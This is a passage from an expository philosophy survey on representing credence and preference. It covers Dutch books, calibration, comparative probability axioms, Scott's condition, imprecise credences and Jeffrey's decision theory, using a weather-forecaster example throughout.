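# Representing credence and preference in agents unsure of their own confidence

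## Credence, preference and three ways a confidence report can be wrong

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, expressed as a number from 0 (certainty that the proposition is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). Philosophers, statisticians and economists use credences to describe agents who are unsure. They combine credences with a measure of how much an agent values different outcomes to explain its choices or advise on them. An observer cannot observe a credence directly and has to infer it from the agent's comparisons (it thinks rain is more likely than snow) or its preferences (it would rather bet on rain than on snow).

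Representation theorems connect these orderings to numbers by proving that numerical functions of a certain kind can describe any ordering that obeys certain axioms. Bradley (2014), in *Decision Theory*, credits Frank Ramsey with the first such derivation for preferences, and Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* with the first rigorous derivation of probabilities and utilities together. The theorems require only the ordering. The agent may not know the numbers that fit it, and can easily get them wrong.

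Suppose a weather forecaster says that rain is 80% likely on days of a certain kind, but bets on those days as if it were 60% likely. In the long run, it rains on 65% of them. The 80% is her stated probability, the number she gives when someone asks how confident she is. The 60% is, on the simplest reading, her credence, and the 65% is a fact about the weather.

### From credence to choice, and back again

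Suppose the forecaster has to decide whether to hold a party in the garden or in a hall. Following Savage, decision theorists represent such a problem as a table, with acts as rows and states of the world as columns. Each cell holds a utility, a number for how good she considers the outcome of that act in that state.

| | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| Garden | 0 | 10 |
| Hall | 3 | 3 |

The expected utility of an act is the sum of its possible utilities, each multiplied by her credence in the state that would produce it. Her credence in rain is 0.6, so the garden has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, and the hall has 3. Standard decision theory recommends the act with the highest expected utility, so she should choose the garden. A neighbour with the same tastes who believes the announced 80% calculates an expected utility of 2 for the garden and books the hall. It actually rains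 on 65% of such days, so the garden is worth 3.5 on average, and the neighbour loses an average of 0.5 units of utility by trusting the forecast.

The same calculation can be used to infer her credence from her choices. The two acts tie at a credence of 0.7, so anyone who knows her utilities and sees her pick the garden can infer that her credence in rain is at most 0.7. One choice gives only a bound, but a series of choices at different stakes narrows the range towards a single figure. That figure is her choice-revealed credence, the credence that best explains her choices given her preferences over outcomes.

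Bets are the usual way to measure credence because their stakes are easy to vary. Suppose a ticket costs *q* dollars and pays $1 if it rains and nothing otherwise. A buyer gains 1 − *q* if it rains and loses *q* if it does not. If her credence in rain is *p*, her expected gain is *p*(1 − *q*) − (1 − *p*)*q*, which simplifies to *p* − *q*. She should buy when the price is below her credence and sell when it is above. The forecaster buys at any price under 60 cents and sells at any price above that, which is what "bets as if rain were 60% likely" means.

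This reading of her bets depends on assumptions about what she wants. If her credence were really 0.8, but each cent she lost mattered to her two and two-thirds times as much as each cent she won, she would still refuse to pay more than 60 cents for the ticket. Her selling price would reveal the difference, because she would not sell a ticket for less than about 91 cents.

The case is harder if money is worth less to her when it rains, say three-eighths of what it is worth on a dry day. With a credence of 0.8, she will then buy below 60 cents and sell above 60 cents, just as she would with a credence of 0.6 if she valued money equally in all weather. No dollar bet on rain can distinguish the two. Savage's theory rules this case out by assuming, as Bradley explains, that the desirability of a consequence doesn't depend on the state in which it comes about.

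A representation theorem starts from an agent's whole preference ordering and recovers both credences and utilities, as far as the axioms allow, rather than taking the utilities as given and solving for the credences. In the version Ethan Bolker proved for Richard Jeffrey's theory, the axioms do not fully determine even the credences.

Other theorems start from comparisons of likelihood and leave preference out. In *Comparative Probabilities*, Konek describes the resulting probability function as a mirror image of the agent's comparisons. The function fully agrees with them when it gives X at least as high a number as Y exactly when the agent is at least as confident of X as of Y. If the forecaster judges only that rain is likelier than dry weather, every number above 0.5 for rain agrees with her judgement equally well. If she also judges rain exactly as likely as drawing one of 60 marked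 tickets from 100 equally likely ones, only 0.6 agrees. Philosophers disagree about whether such a number names a real state of the agent or just summarises the pattern. This matters in the forecaster's case, because someone could insist that she really believes the 80% and that her betting is what needs explaining. For now the 60% counts as her credence.

### Sure loss

Betting prices are also the basis of a well-known argument that credences should obey the axioms of probability. Under these axioms, no proposition has a negative probability, every logical truth has probability 1, and the probability that one of two incompatible propositions is true is the sum of their probabilities. Credences that obey the axioms are called coherent.

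Suppose the forecaster would pay 60 cents for the rain ticket and also 45 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the day stays dry. Someone who sells her both collects $1.05. Exactly one ticket will pay, so she loses 5 cents whether or not it rains, and the seller doesn't need to know anything about the weather. A set of bets that are each fair by the agent's own numbers but together lose money in every possible case is called a sure loss, or Dutch book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains that prices that violate the axioms always allow such a set. In 1955, R. Sherman Lehman and John Kemeny independently proved a converse, that prices that obey the axioms allow no such set, given suitable limits on the bets.

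The arithmetic is clearer than what it proves about rationality. The forecaster can decline to bet, and she would be sure to gain 5 cents if a customer *bought* both tickets from her at those prices. So the problem with incoherence can hardly be that it costs her money. A better reading is that her prices value the same thing in two ways, since she treats a guaranteed dollar as worth $1.05. Bets about her own state of mind add a further complication. Roush (2016), in *Knowledge of Our Own Beliefs*, argues that people can be badly mistaken about what they believe without thereby exposing themselves to a sure loss.

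The forecaster in the original example is not in this position as long as she prices the dry ticket at 40 cents. Her prices are then coherent, and they would stay coherent if it rained on every such day or on none. A rival who knew the true rate of 65% could buy her rain tickets at 60 cents and make an average of 5 cents on each, but would lose 60 cents per ticket on dry days. Her inaccuracy therefore loses her money on average, but she isn't guaranteed to lose on any given day.

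Announcing 80% costs her no money at the betting window unless she trades on it. If she bought tickets for 80 cents to match her broadcast while selling them for 60 cents at another window, a trader could take 20 cents from her on every ticket without risk.

### Calibration and the three gaps

An agent is calibrated if the propositions it gives probability *x* turn out to be true a fraction *x* of the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* describes this with a curve that gives the objective probability that a proposition is true when a person believes it to degree *x*. Perfect calibration is the straight line on which the two are equal. The forecaster's curve passes through (0.60, 0.65). Psychologists who measure such curves find that people's reliability varies systematically with their confidence, and that people tend to be overconfident when their confidence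 is high.

The definition applies to credences and to stated probabilities alike, and the forecaster does differently on each.

| Comparison | Figures | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Report with credence | 80% and 60% | The report overstates her confidence by 20 points |
| Credence with frequency | 60% and 65% | The credence is 5 points too low |
| Report with frequency | 80% and 65% | The report is 15 points too high |

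So her on-air forecasts are overconfident, while her bets are slightly underconfident. The forecasts overstate her credence by 20 points, but her credence is 5 points too low, so the forecasts are 15 points too high overall. The two errors can also cancel. If she had announced 65%, her forecasts would have been perfectly calibrated but would still have misstated her credence. Announcing her actual credence of 60% would have been candid but miscalibrated by 5 points.

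Good calibration in the reports is therefore weak evidence of candour, and pooling days on which she had different credences makes it weaker. Suppose she says 80% on 200 days. On 100 of them she bets at 60% and it rains 65 times; on the other 100 she bets at 90% and it rains 95 times. It rains on 160 of the 200 days, so her reports are perfectly calibrated, even though she never reported what she thought. Calibration also doesn't make a forecast useful. In a place where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is calibrated but can't help anyone choose a day for a party.

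Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast*, distinguished three ways a weather forecast can be good. Consistency is the match between the forecaster's judgement and the forecast, quality is the match between the forecast and the weather, and value is the benefit users get from acting on the forecast, which the neighbour in the hall was missing. Murphy's three do not include the direct comparison of judgement with weather, which is the middle row of the table. When Brooks and Doswell (1996) applied the scheme to forecasts and observations, they conceded that they could say nothing about consistency. Forecasts and outcomes are only two of the three figures, and the third, the forecaster's own judgement, has to come from another source, such as her bets.

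Even when all three figures are known, small gaps between them are hard to establish. If it rained on 65 of 100 such days, and the days were independent, the count would be nearly four standard deviations below the number expected at 80%, but only about one above the number expected at 60%. That would be enough to discredit her reports, but her credence could quite possibly still be calibrated. A five-point excess over 60% would reach two standard deviations only after nearly 400 days.

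The gap between report and credence can also have different causes, even when all three figures are the same. The forecaster may know that she is 60% confident but say 80% because viewers complain more about unannounced rain than about carrying an umbrella for nothing. Or she may sincerely report 80% because she has a false opinion about her own credence. In that case she fails the condition of Self-Transparency, which requires an agent to be certain what its credences are, and to be right.

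### Doubting a credence one knows one has

An agent who knows her own credences perfectly can still have a different doubt, about whether her evidence supports them. The forecaster may be certain that her credence in rain is 0.6 and still wonder whether her charts and instruments support that number.

Carr (2019), in *A modesty proposal*, isolates this doubt with an example. Jane has credence 0.5 in a hypothesis. A reliable friend tells her that someone has almost certainly drugged her tea with "agnosticillin", which tends to make people's credences too high or too low for their evidence. The drug has no effect that Jane could notice by introspection, and she can still tell what her credences are. In fact nobody drugged her, and her credence is entirely rational, but she cannot know that. Carr concludes that Jane should be uncertain whether her credence is rational. It does not follow that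 she should change it, because she has no more reason to think it too high than too low. Carr distinguishes this uncertainty from what she calls introspective uncertainty, uncertainty about what one's credences are or how one updates them.

Dorst (2018), in *Higher-Order Uncertainty*, uses C for whatever credences an agent actually has and P for whatever credences its total evidence warrants. The forecaster may be unsure whether C(rain) = P(rain) for either of two reasons. She may know that C(rain) is 0.6 but not what her evidence warrants, which is Jane's position. Or she may know that her evidence warrants 0.6 but not whether she is 60% or 80% confident. Studying the charts more carefully might help in the first case, but in the second she would learn nothing new, since she already knows what they support.

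Evidential support also differs from frequency. Dorst points out that someone who is 50% confident that a fair coin will land heads is not overconfident, even if it lands tails. The same holds over long runs. Suppose all the evidence available to the forecaster warrants 60% confidence in rain, but it rains on 65% of such days because of an uncharted warm current. A credence of 60% is then miscalibrated, but it is what her evidence supports. Once she sees the record of past days, her evidence changes and may no longer support 60%.

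A theory built on comparisons or preferences supplies only one of these quantities directly, the 0.6. The 65% does not appear in the forecaster's ordering, and the axioms permit that ordering whatever the weather turns out to be. Announcing 80% is an act, so her preferences might explain it, as they would if she feared complaints. They explain it less easily if she misjudged her own confidence. An ordering can include her doubts only if it ranks propositions such as "my credence in rain is above 0.7" or "my evidence warrants 0.6" alongside propositions about rain. The founders' theorems allow this, but the agent can then be wrong, within the theory, about the numbers the theory uses to describe her. Which of these gaps can such a theory describe, and what must it assume about the agent's knowledge of herself?

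## Starting from judgements of what is more likely

The forecaster could say at once that rain is more likely than snow tomorrow. She might take much longer to decide whether she is 60% or 65% confident of rain, and she might distrust her answer. Bílková, Frittella and colleagues (2022), in *Qualitative reasoning in a two-layered framework*, imagine two people, Paula and Quinn, who each claim to own a dog that someone has found. Announcing 65% confidence that the dog is Paula's would sound bizarre, but a listener who has heard both stories can often tell which is more convincing.

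Comparativists conclude that comparative confidence, an agent's judgement that one proposition is at least as likely as another, is more basic than numerical credence. On their view, a number such as 0.6 describes where a proposition stands in the agent's whole pattern of comparisons, much as a length in metres describes how a plank compares with other objects. This would explain why feeling fairly confident of rain doesn't seem to call for 0.6 in particular. It also allows an agent to have no opinion about how two propositions compare. Konek gives the example of someone with no view on whether copper passing £2 a pound is more plausible than nickel passing £3. Assigning an exact credence to each would imply that the person had a view.

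### De Finetti's axioms and the five-possibility counterexample

The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti proposed five axioms for comparative confidence:

1. *Nontriviality.* A tautology is strictly likelier than a contradiction, so the agent can't find everything equally likely.
2. *Nonnegativity.* Every proposition is at least as likely as a contradiction.
3. *Transitivity.* If X is at least as likely as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as likely as Z.
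4. *Totality.* Of any two propositions, the agent finds at least one to be at least as likely as the other. She may call them equal, but she may not decline to compare them.
5. *Quasi-additivity.* If Z is incompatible with both X and Y, then X is at least as likely as Y exactly when X-or-Z is at least as likely as Y-or-Z. An agent who finds rain likelier than snow must also find rain-or-sunshine likelier than snow-or-sunshine, if no two of the three can occur together.

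Any ordering that fully agrees with a probability function satisfies all five. De Finetti conjectured that the reverse also holds, and in 1959 Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg showed that it doesn't. Their counterexample needs only five possibilities, *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* and *e*, exactly one of which is true. Suppose an agent makes these four judgements:

- *d* is less likely than *a*-or-*c*
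- *b*-or-*c* is less likely than *a*-or-*d*
- *a*-or-*e* is less likely than *c*-or-*d*
- *a*-or-*c*-or-*d* is less likely than *b*-or-*e*

A probability function *p* that agreed with her would have to satisfy four inequalities:

- *p*(*d*) < *p*(*a*) + *p*(*c*)
- *p*(*b*) + *p*(*c*) < *p*(*a*) + *p*(*d*)
- *p*(*a*) + *p*(*e*) < *p*(*c*) + *p*(*d*)
- *p*(*a*) + *p*(*c*) + *p*(*d*) < *p*(*b*) + *p*(*e*)

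The left-hand sides add up to 2*p*(*a*) + *p*(*b*) + 2*p*(*c*) + 2*p*(*d*) + *p*(*e*), and so do the right-hand sides. This sum would have to be smaller than itself, so no probability function fits.

An agent could make these judgements and still satisfy de Finetti's axioms. To build such an ordering, we can give *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* and *e* the weights 2, 4, 5, 7 and 10 and rank sets of possibilities by total weight. The only ties between sets with no members in common are the four pairs above, at 7, 9, 12 and 14, and we break each one the way the agent does. Where two tied sets overlap, we remove the members they share and follow the agent's judgement about what remains. No three sets have the same total, so breaking the ties can't create a cycle, and adding the same possibility to both sets never changes which ranks higher. The ordering therefore satisfies all five axioms.

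The four judgements cause trouble only in combination. Suppose the agent holds a $1 ticket on each of the four propositions she finds less likely, and pays one cent per ticket to swap it for one on the corresponding proposition she finds more likely.

| True possibility | Winning tickets before the swaps | Winning tickets after |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | 2 | 2 |
| *b* | 1 | 1 |
| *c* | 2 | 2 |
| *d* | 2 | 2 |
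| *e* | 1 | 1 |

She has spent four cents and has the same winnings as before in every case. Icard (2016) generalises this kind of trade in *Pragmatic Considerations on Comparative Probability*, proving that an agent's preferred acts leave her systematically open to dominance (ending up with something that another course of action was bound to beat) if and only if no probability function can represent her comparisons. Like the Dutch book argument, this argument assumes a link between judgement and action, in this case that she prefers a prize on whichever of two propositions she judges likelier. But she doesn't need to know any of her credences, or even to have numerical ones.

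### Scott's condition

In 1964 the logician Dana Scott gave a condition that closes the gap. It applies to two lists of propositions, X₁ to Xₙ and Y₁ to Yₙ, that contain the same number of truths whichever possibility obtains. If the agent finds each Xᵢ at least as likely as Yᵢ, she must find the two equally likely in every pair. The tickets in the table form two such lists, and the agent who swapped them breaks the condition four times.

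Scott proved that when there are finitely many propositions, a probability function fully agrees with an agent's comparisons if and only if the comparisons satisfy this condition along with nontriviality, nonnegativity and totality. These conditions imply transitivity and quasi-additivity. Transitivity follows because the lists X, Y, Z and Y, Z, X have the same members, so the agent can't find X at least as likely as Y, Y at least as likely as Z, and Z strictly more likely than X.

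Half of the proof is easy. If a probability function agrees with the agent's judgements, the probabilities in each list add up to the number of truths she should expect in that list. That number is the same for both lists, so if one X is more likely than its partner, another X must be less likely than its partner.

The converse is harder to prove, and Konek explains it by treating comparisons as gambles. If the agent finds X at least as likely as Y, she should accept a gamble that pays her $1 if X is true and costs her $1 if Y is true, as well as any combination of such gambles at any stakes. If she finds X strictly less likely than Y, that gamble is bad, and so is any weighted average of bad gambles. Scott's condition guarantees that no gamble is both acceptable and bad. A flat surface then separates the two collections, by a standard theorem of geometry. A gamble's signed distance from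 that surface serves as its expected value, which is negative for bad gambles and zero or positive for acceptable ones. If these values are rescaled so that a certain dollar is worth 1, the value of a $1 ticket on X is the probability of X.

Scott's condition weakens the argument for starting from comparisons because they are easy to make. The listener can easily judge between Paula and Quinn, but even five possibilities make 32 propositions and 496 pairs. The condition also applies to lists of every length, so nobody could check their own comparisons against it by reflection. A defender can reply that the condition describes ideally rational comparisons, and that people who fall short of it still find comparing easier than producing a number.

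### When the comparisons fix a single number

Scott's theorem guarantees at least one probability function, and often there are many. Savage obtained a unique one by assuming that the agent makes very fine comparisons. *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability* (Neth, 2023) restates the assumption as follows. Whenever X is strictly more likely than Z, the agent can divide all the possibilities into finitely many events, each so improbable that adding any one of them to Z still leaves Z less likely than X. Savage argued that coin tosses can provide these events. With enough tosses, any particular sequence of heads and tails becomes so unlikely that adding it to Z doesn't change the comparison, and the agent needn't think the coin is fair.

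Together with de Finetti's axioms, this assumption makes Scott's condition unnecessary. It guarantees that the agent can divide the possibilities into *n* equally likely events, for any *n*. We can then estimate her credence in rain by counting how many of those events she can combine before they become likelier than rain, and dividing by *n*. Suppose the forecaster does regard a coin as fair, and so finds all 1,024 sequences of ten tosses equally likely. If she finds rain likelier than any 614 of them together but less likely than any 615, her credence is between 0.5996 and 0.6006. With more tosses, the range narrows towards a single number.

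The drawback is that there must be infinitely many possibilities. It would be odd to require this of every rational agent, and Neth treats it as a condition for measuring credence precisely, not for having comparisons at all. Precise measurement is sometimes possible without it. Elliott, in the undated manuscript *The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence*, describes an ordering of four possibilities in which three are equally likely and the fourth is as likely as any two of those three together. The only probabilities that fit are 1/5 for each of the three and 2/5 for the fourth.

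### Agents who cannot compare everything

Totality is the least plausible of de Finetti's axioms as a description of people, and arguably as a demand on them. *How to Read a Representor* (Elliott 2025) adapts an example from Peter Fishburn. Someone hands you an old pack of cards and tells you that some are missing, but not how many or which. Is it more likely that the next card will be a heart, or that the world's population in 2100 will be over 12 billion? You may have some confidence in each and still have no answer. Some philosophers think you *shouldn't* have one when the evidence is this unspecific.

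Bernard Koopman had built a theory of comparative probability without totality by 1940. Later theorists represent an agent whose judgements aren't total with a set of probability functions instead of one. The usual rule is that she finds X at least as likely as Y exactly when every function in the set gives X at least as high a probability as Y. If some functions rank X higher and others rank Y higher, she has no view about which is more likely.

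This no longer requires her to compare everything, but she must still draw out the consequences of the comparisons she makes. Konek describes a game-show contestant who thinks the prize is more likely to be behind door *a* than door *b*, and more likely to be behind *b* than *c*, and has no other opinions. Every probability function that respects her judgements makes *a*-or-*c* more likely than *b*-or-*c*. She has no view about that pair, so no set of probability functions represents her exactly, even though none of her opinions is mistaken.

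David Rios Insua in 1992, and Shiri Alon and Ehud Lehrer in 2014, found the condition that such sets require, which is a stronger variant of Scott's. Suppose the agent finds each X in one list at least as likely as its partner Y in another. Suppose also that after *k* copies of A are added to the Xs and *k* copies of B to the Ys, the two lists have the same number of true items in every case. Then she must find B at least as likely as A, because B has to make up for any likelihood the Ys lack. For the contestant, the first list could start with only *a* and the second with only *b*, with A as *b*-or-*c* and B as *a*-or-*c*.

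A weaker standard, which the contestant meets, is that some single probability function must respect all the comparisons an agent makes, both strict and non-strict. Konek left open exactly what this standard requires when nontriviality and nonnegativity are not assumed. Mierzewski (2025) gives necessary and sufficient conditions in *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability*.

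Theorists also disagree about how to interpret a set of probability functions. In Elliott's example, Sally is about to toss a magician's coin that might be biased to any degree in either direction. Almost every function in her set makes heads on the next toss likelier than heads on both of the next two tosses. The exceptions are the functions that make heads certain or impossible, and on those the two are equally likely. By the usual rule, Sally finds the single head strictly likelier. But if strict comparisons and ties both require every function to agree, she can't compare the two propositions.

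### No definite credence, or a hidden one

Suppose a theorist represents a forecaster with a set of probability functions that together assign rain every value from 0.4 to 0.6. This might mean that there is no fact about which number in that range is her credence. Or it might mean that her credence is exactly 0.6 and guides what she does, but she can't tell by introspection where in the range it lies. Elliott distinguishes these readings because the first describes her beliefs themselves, while the second describes a limit on what she knows about them.

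An agent without a definite credence bets differently from one who has one. Konek considers an urn of ten balls, of which between three and seven are black, and a gamble that pays £10 if a black ball is drawn. If you know nothing more about the number of black balls, you might buy the gamble for up to £3 and sell it for no less than £7. Similarly, a forecaster whose credence in rain is indeterminate between 0.4 and 0.6 buys a ticket that pays $1 if it rains for less than 40 cents and sells one for more than 60. At 50 cents, she prefers neither buying nor selling to doing nothing. Cutting the price to 48 cents improves the offer for a buyer, but she still doesn't prefer to buy.

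A forecaster with a hidden credence of 0.6 has no such gap. She buys a rain ticket at 50 cents, perhaps to her own surprise. She also always chooses the rain ticket over a ticket on drawing one of 50 marked balls from an urn of 100, while a forecaster with no definite credence has no preference between the two.

This test works only if her hidden credence determines her choices. If she stops to ask what her credence is, can't tell, and refuses any trade that would be bad at either end of the range, the gap between her buying and selling prices will be the same as that of a forecaster with no definite credence. Bets made under that policy therefore can't be used to distinguish the two. A record of her earlier, unreflective choices might be, because she could learn her credence from it, while the other forecaster would find only a record of indecision.

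Elliott argues that an agent can be described as vaguely having each of several credences only if they span a narrow range. People with credences of 0.339 and 0.341 act almost identically, so one agent can resemble both. An agent whose set covers everything from 0 to 1 behaves like neither a person who is certain of rain nor a person who is certain it will stay dry. The problem already arises for a range from 0.4 to 0.6. At 50 cents, an agent at 0.4 sells and an agent at 0.6 buys, but the indefinite forecaster has no preference for either. She is better described as being in a third state, which only the set as a whole represents. Comparativists can accept this, because on their reading the set records the comparisons that all its functions share, and no single function in it has to describe her.

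### Comparisons about comparisons

The forecaster with a hidden credence finds rain more likely than dry weather, but she may doubt that she does. *Qualitative probability as an intensional logic* (Gärdenfors, 1975) develops a logic that can represent such a doubt. In this logic, a comparison such as "φ is at most as likely as ψ" can appear on either side of another comparison.

In the models for this logic, each possible world has its own probability measure, which gives the agent's credences at that world. "Rain is likelier than dry weather" is true in a world if that world's measure gives rain a higher probability than dry weather. The sentence therefore corresponds to a set of worlds, as any proposition about the weather does, and the agent can be more or less confident in it. The table lists four worlds that differ in the weather and in the forecaster's credence in rain. The last column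 gives the weights she assigns to them when her credence in rain is 0.6.

| World | Weather | Her credence in rain there | Weight she gives the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rain | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 2 | Dry | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 3 | Rain | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 4 | Dry | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Suppose world 1 is actual. The rain worlds have a total weight of 0.6, so she finds rain more likely than dry weather. But she gives a total weight of 0.7 to the worlds in which she finds dry weather more likely. She is therefore more confident that she leans towards dry weather than that she leans towards rain, though she actually leans towards rain. Her weights obey the axioms of probability, so her comparisons satisfy de Finetti's axioms and Scott's condition.

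An axiom of the logic amounts to introspection only if it connects the measure in one world with the measures in others. The axioms that carry over Scott's condition constrain each world's measure separately, so they don't amount to introspection and wouldn't correct the forecaster in world 1. Burgess (2010), in *Axiomatizing the Logic of Comparative Probability*, notes that Gärdenfors's axiomatisation uses an infinite family of these axiom schemes, and replaces them with an unusual rule of inference.

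Two further principles would require the agent to be certain about her own comparisons. The language can express both because Gärdenfors defined certainty by comparison. As *Belief as Willingness to Bet* (2014) explains, φ has probability 1 when it is at least as likely as a tautology. Positive introspection requires that if the agent finds φ at least as likely as ψ, she is certain that she does. Negative introspection requires that if she doesn't, she is certain that she doesn't. In a finite model, the two together mean that every world she gives any weight has the same ordering as the actual one, which is Self-Transparency for comparisons. This guarantees certainty about a numerical credence only if the ordering fixes the number, since two worlds can share an ordering and have different measures. Models that attach numerical credences to propositions about credences drop that restriction.

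The argument from ease doesn't extend very far to nested comparisons. Bílková and colleagues describe these as cumbersome and rare in ordinary reasoning, and leave them out of their logic. Simple cases, such as "I think I believe Paula more than Quinn", are familiar. But an agent who has trouble telling which of two propositions she finds more likely is unlikely to find it easy to compare propositions about those very judgements.

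### Credences for partly irrational agents

An agent can make orderly judgements of what is more likely and still make choices that no expected-utility theory allows. In a problem devised by Maurice Allais, some people prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. They also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. If getting nothing has utility 0, the first preference requires 0.11 × *u*($1 million) to be greater than 0.10 × *u*($5 million), and the second requires it to be smaller. Ramsey's and Savage's theorems therefore do not apply to these people. But they presumably used credences to choose, so it would be strange to conclude that they have none.

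Neth's theorem recovers credences from a much smaller part of an agent's preferences. It uses only bets with two prizes, one better than the other, and counts the agent as finding X at least as likely as Y if she weakly prefers to have the better prize ride on X. Within this class of bets she must meet five conditions:

- There are some two prizes between which she is not indifferent.
- Her preference between betting on X and betting on Y doesn't change with the prizes.
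- For any given pair of prizes, she can rank all the bets, and ranks them transitively.
- She never prefers a bet to getting its better prize for certain, or prefers getting its worse prize for certain to the bet.
- If she gets the better prize in some further case as well, and that case is incompatible with both X and Y, her preference between the two bets stays the same.

Neth proves that an agent meets these conditions if and only if her comparisons satisfy de Finetti's axioms. If her comparisons also satisfy Savage's assumption about fine comparisons, they determine a unique probability function. The theorem does not constrain her other preferences, which can follow Allais's pattern, form cycles or be missing.

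Neth's conditions make it possible to give the agent advice. Suppose Ann would rather win $1 if a marble is red than $1 if it is black, so she thinks red is more likely. She then has to choose between a bet that pays $1 on red and $2 on yellow, and one that pays $1 on black and $2 on yellow. She should take the first, but Neth's conditions allow her to prefer the second, so telling her this could be useful. Under Savage's axioms, anyone whose credences the theory could measure would already prefer the right bet.

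The conditions still exclude some agents who seem to have credences. A person who enjoys gambling may prefer a bet to getting its better prize for certain. A Zen monk who is indifferent to every prize can think rain is more likely than snow without preferring any bet to another. Neth takes these cases to support the view that judgements of what is more likely are psychologically real, that preferences are evidence of these judgements, and that numerical credences are a device for describing them.

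The theorem does not depend on what the agent believes about her own confidence, and her reports of that confidence matter only if she is choosing between bets on what she will say.

### Whether the ordering leaves anything out

Elliott questions both the motives for comparativism and its adequacy. Almost everyone agrees that believers don't have literal numbers in their heads and that some pairs of propositions may be incomparable, so these points don't favour comparativists in particular. Intransitive comparisons provide a stronger argument. People can apparently find X more likely than Y, Y more likely than Z, and Z more likely than X. No assignment of degrees of belief could produce that pattern, so the comparisons can't rest on degrees. Elliott is inclined to agree, but it doesn't follow that the degrees rest on the comparisons, because both might be ways of describing a whole state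 of belief through its connections with evidence and behaviour.

The objection to its adequacy concerns ratios, and Elliott's manuscript gives a case small enough to check by hand. In the version below, three people consider whether tomorrow will be rainy, cloudy but dry, or sunny.

| | Rain | Cloud | Sun | Utility on sun that matches 1 unit on cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3/6 | 2/6 | 1/6 | 2 |
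| Ben | 4/8 | 3/8 | 1/8 | 3 |
| Cleo | 5/10 | 4/10 | 1/10 | 4 |

All three make the same comparison between every pair of events. For example, each finds rain as likely as cloud-or-sun, and cloud more likely than sun. But they choose differently when offered either 1 unit of utility if it is cloudy or 2.5 units if it is sunny. Ana bets on sun, because that bet is worth about 0.42 to her and the bet on cloud is worth about 0.33. Ben and Cleo bet on cloud.

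A difference in taste can't explain this. All three treat rain as an even chance, so an observer can use their bets on rain to measure the differences in utility they assign to the prizes, without knowing their credences in cloud or sun. The rate at which each person exchanges prizes on cloud for prizes on sun then gives the ratio of their credences in cloud and sun. Elliott proves that preferences meeting certain conditions determine a unique probability function in this way, even when comparisons of likelihood are compatible with several. Elliott assumes that confidence is a real psychological quantity, and concludes that it sometimes involves more than such comparisons.

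A comparativist can reply that the list of comparisons was too short and should include conditional ones. Ana finds cloud, given no rain, exactly as likely as rain-or-sun with no condition, since both are 2/3. Ben finds the first more likely, at 3/4 against 5/8. This separates Ana from Ben, but Ben and Cleo agree on every conditional comparison as well. Insisting on infinitely many possibilities doesn't help either. Elliott describes infinite cases in which the ordering still fits more than one function, and points out that a single finite case is enough for the objection.

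The more promising reply adds other propositions for Ben and Cleo to compare. Ben should find cloud exactly as likely as getting one of three given sequences, out of the eight possible, from three fair coin tosses, and Cleo should find it likelier than that. With enough coins, the comparisons would fix all the ratios. Elliott allows that this might work, but asks why we should think every agent with definite ratios has such further comparisons. The exchange rates already account for the ratios. Density is similar, since putting two equal blocks together doesn't double their density, and explaining "twice as dense" requires mass and volume.

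People can usually compare a proposition with coin tosses if asked, and the comparativist can appeal to those comparisons. But it is unclear whether Ben had the comparison before anyone asked. If a disposition to make it is enough, comparativism survives, but it has to count comparisons that he has never made. If it isn't enough, his choices already reflect a ratio that his comparisons don't. Someone who knows only how Ben and Cleo rank the three kinds of weather, and how much they value each prize, can't predict that Ben will take 3.5 units on sun over 1 unit on cloud and that Cleo will refuse.

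## Starting from preference: the Jeffrey–Bolker theorem

Ben and Cleo agreed on every comparison of likelihood between rain, cloud and sun, but they chose differently when prizes were at stake. In a theory that starts from preference, that difference can serve as evidence. Richard Jeffrey set out such a theory in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), and the mathematician Ethan Bolker proved its representation theorem. An agent in this theory ranks propositions by how good she thinks it would be for each to be true. She can rank propositions about her own beliefs and preferences just as she ranks propositions about the weather, which is much harder to do in Savage's theory.

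### Acts, states and outcomes as propositions

In *Decision*, Jeffrey describes a choice as a decision to make some proposition true. "The party is in the garden" is a proposition the forecaster can make true, "it rains" is one she can't, and "the guests get wet" depends on both. Savage would call these an act, a state and an outcome. In Jeffrey's theory, she has a credence in each and finds each more or less desirable.

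The desirability of a proposition X is an average over the ways it could be true. Suppose X₁ to Xₙ are incompatible and together cover every way for X to be true. If P is the agent's credence and V is desirability, then

V(X) = P(X₁ | X) × V(X₁) + … + P(Xₙ | X) × V(Xₙ)

Here P(X₁ | X) is her credence in X₁ given X. If the forecaster's credence in rain given a garden party is 0.6, the formula gives the party a desirability of 4, the same as its expected utility in Savage's table. The two theories can give different answers when an agent's choice is evidence about the state of the world.

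Desirability is easiest to understand as the value of news. Jeffrey gives the example of a man who prefers death to dishonour and would very probably die if dishonoured.

| | Dishonoured today | Not dishonoured today |
|---|---|---|
| Dead tomorrow | credence 0.33, desirability 0 | credence 0.33, desirability 1 |
| Alive tomorrow | credence 0.01, desirability −100 | credence 0.33, desirability 10 |

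The desirability of being dead tomorrow is 0.5 and that of being dishonoured is about −2.9, so he does prefer death to dishonour. But this does not mean that he would rather keep his honour than his life, since the desirability of being alive is about 6.8 and that of not being dishonoured is 5.5. Learning that he will be alive is better because he can then be almost certain that he has kept his honour, whereas learning that he has kept his honour leaves him with an even chance of dying.

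### What Savage asks an agent to rank

In the simplest version of Savage's theorem, the agent must rank every possible way of assigning outcomes to states. Suppose the forecaster's states are rain and dry, and the outcomes are a wet garden party, a dry garden party and a party in the hall. She is considering two of the nine possible assignments, but she must also rank the others, including one that produces a dry garden party in the rain.

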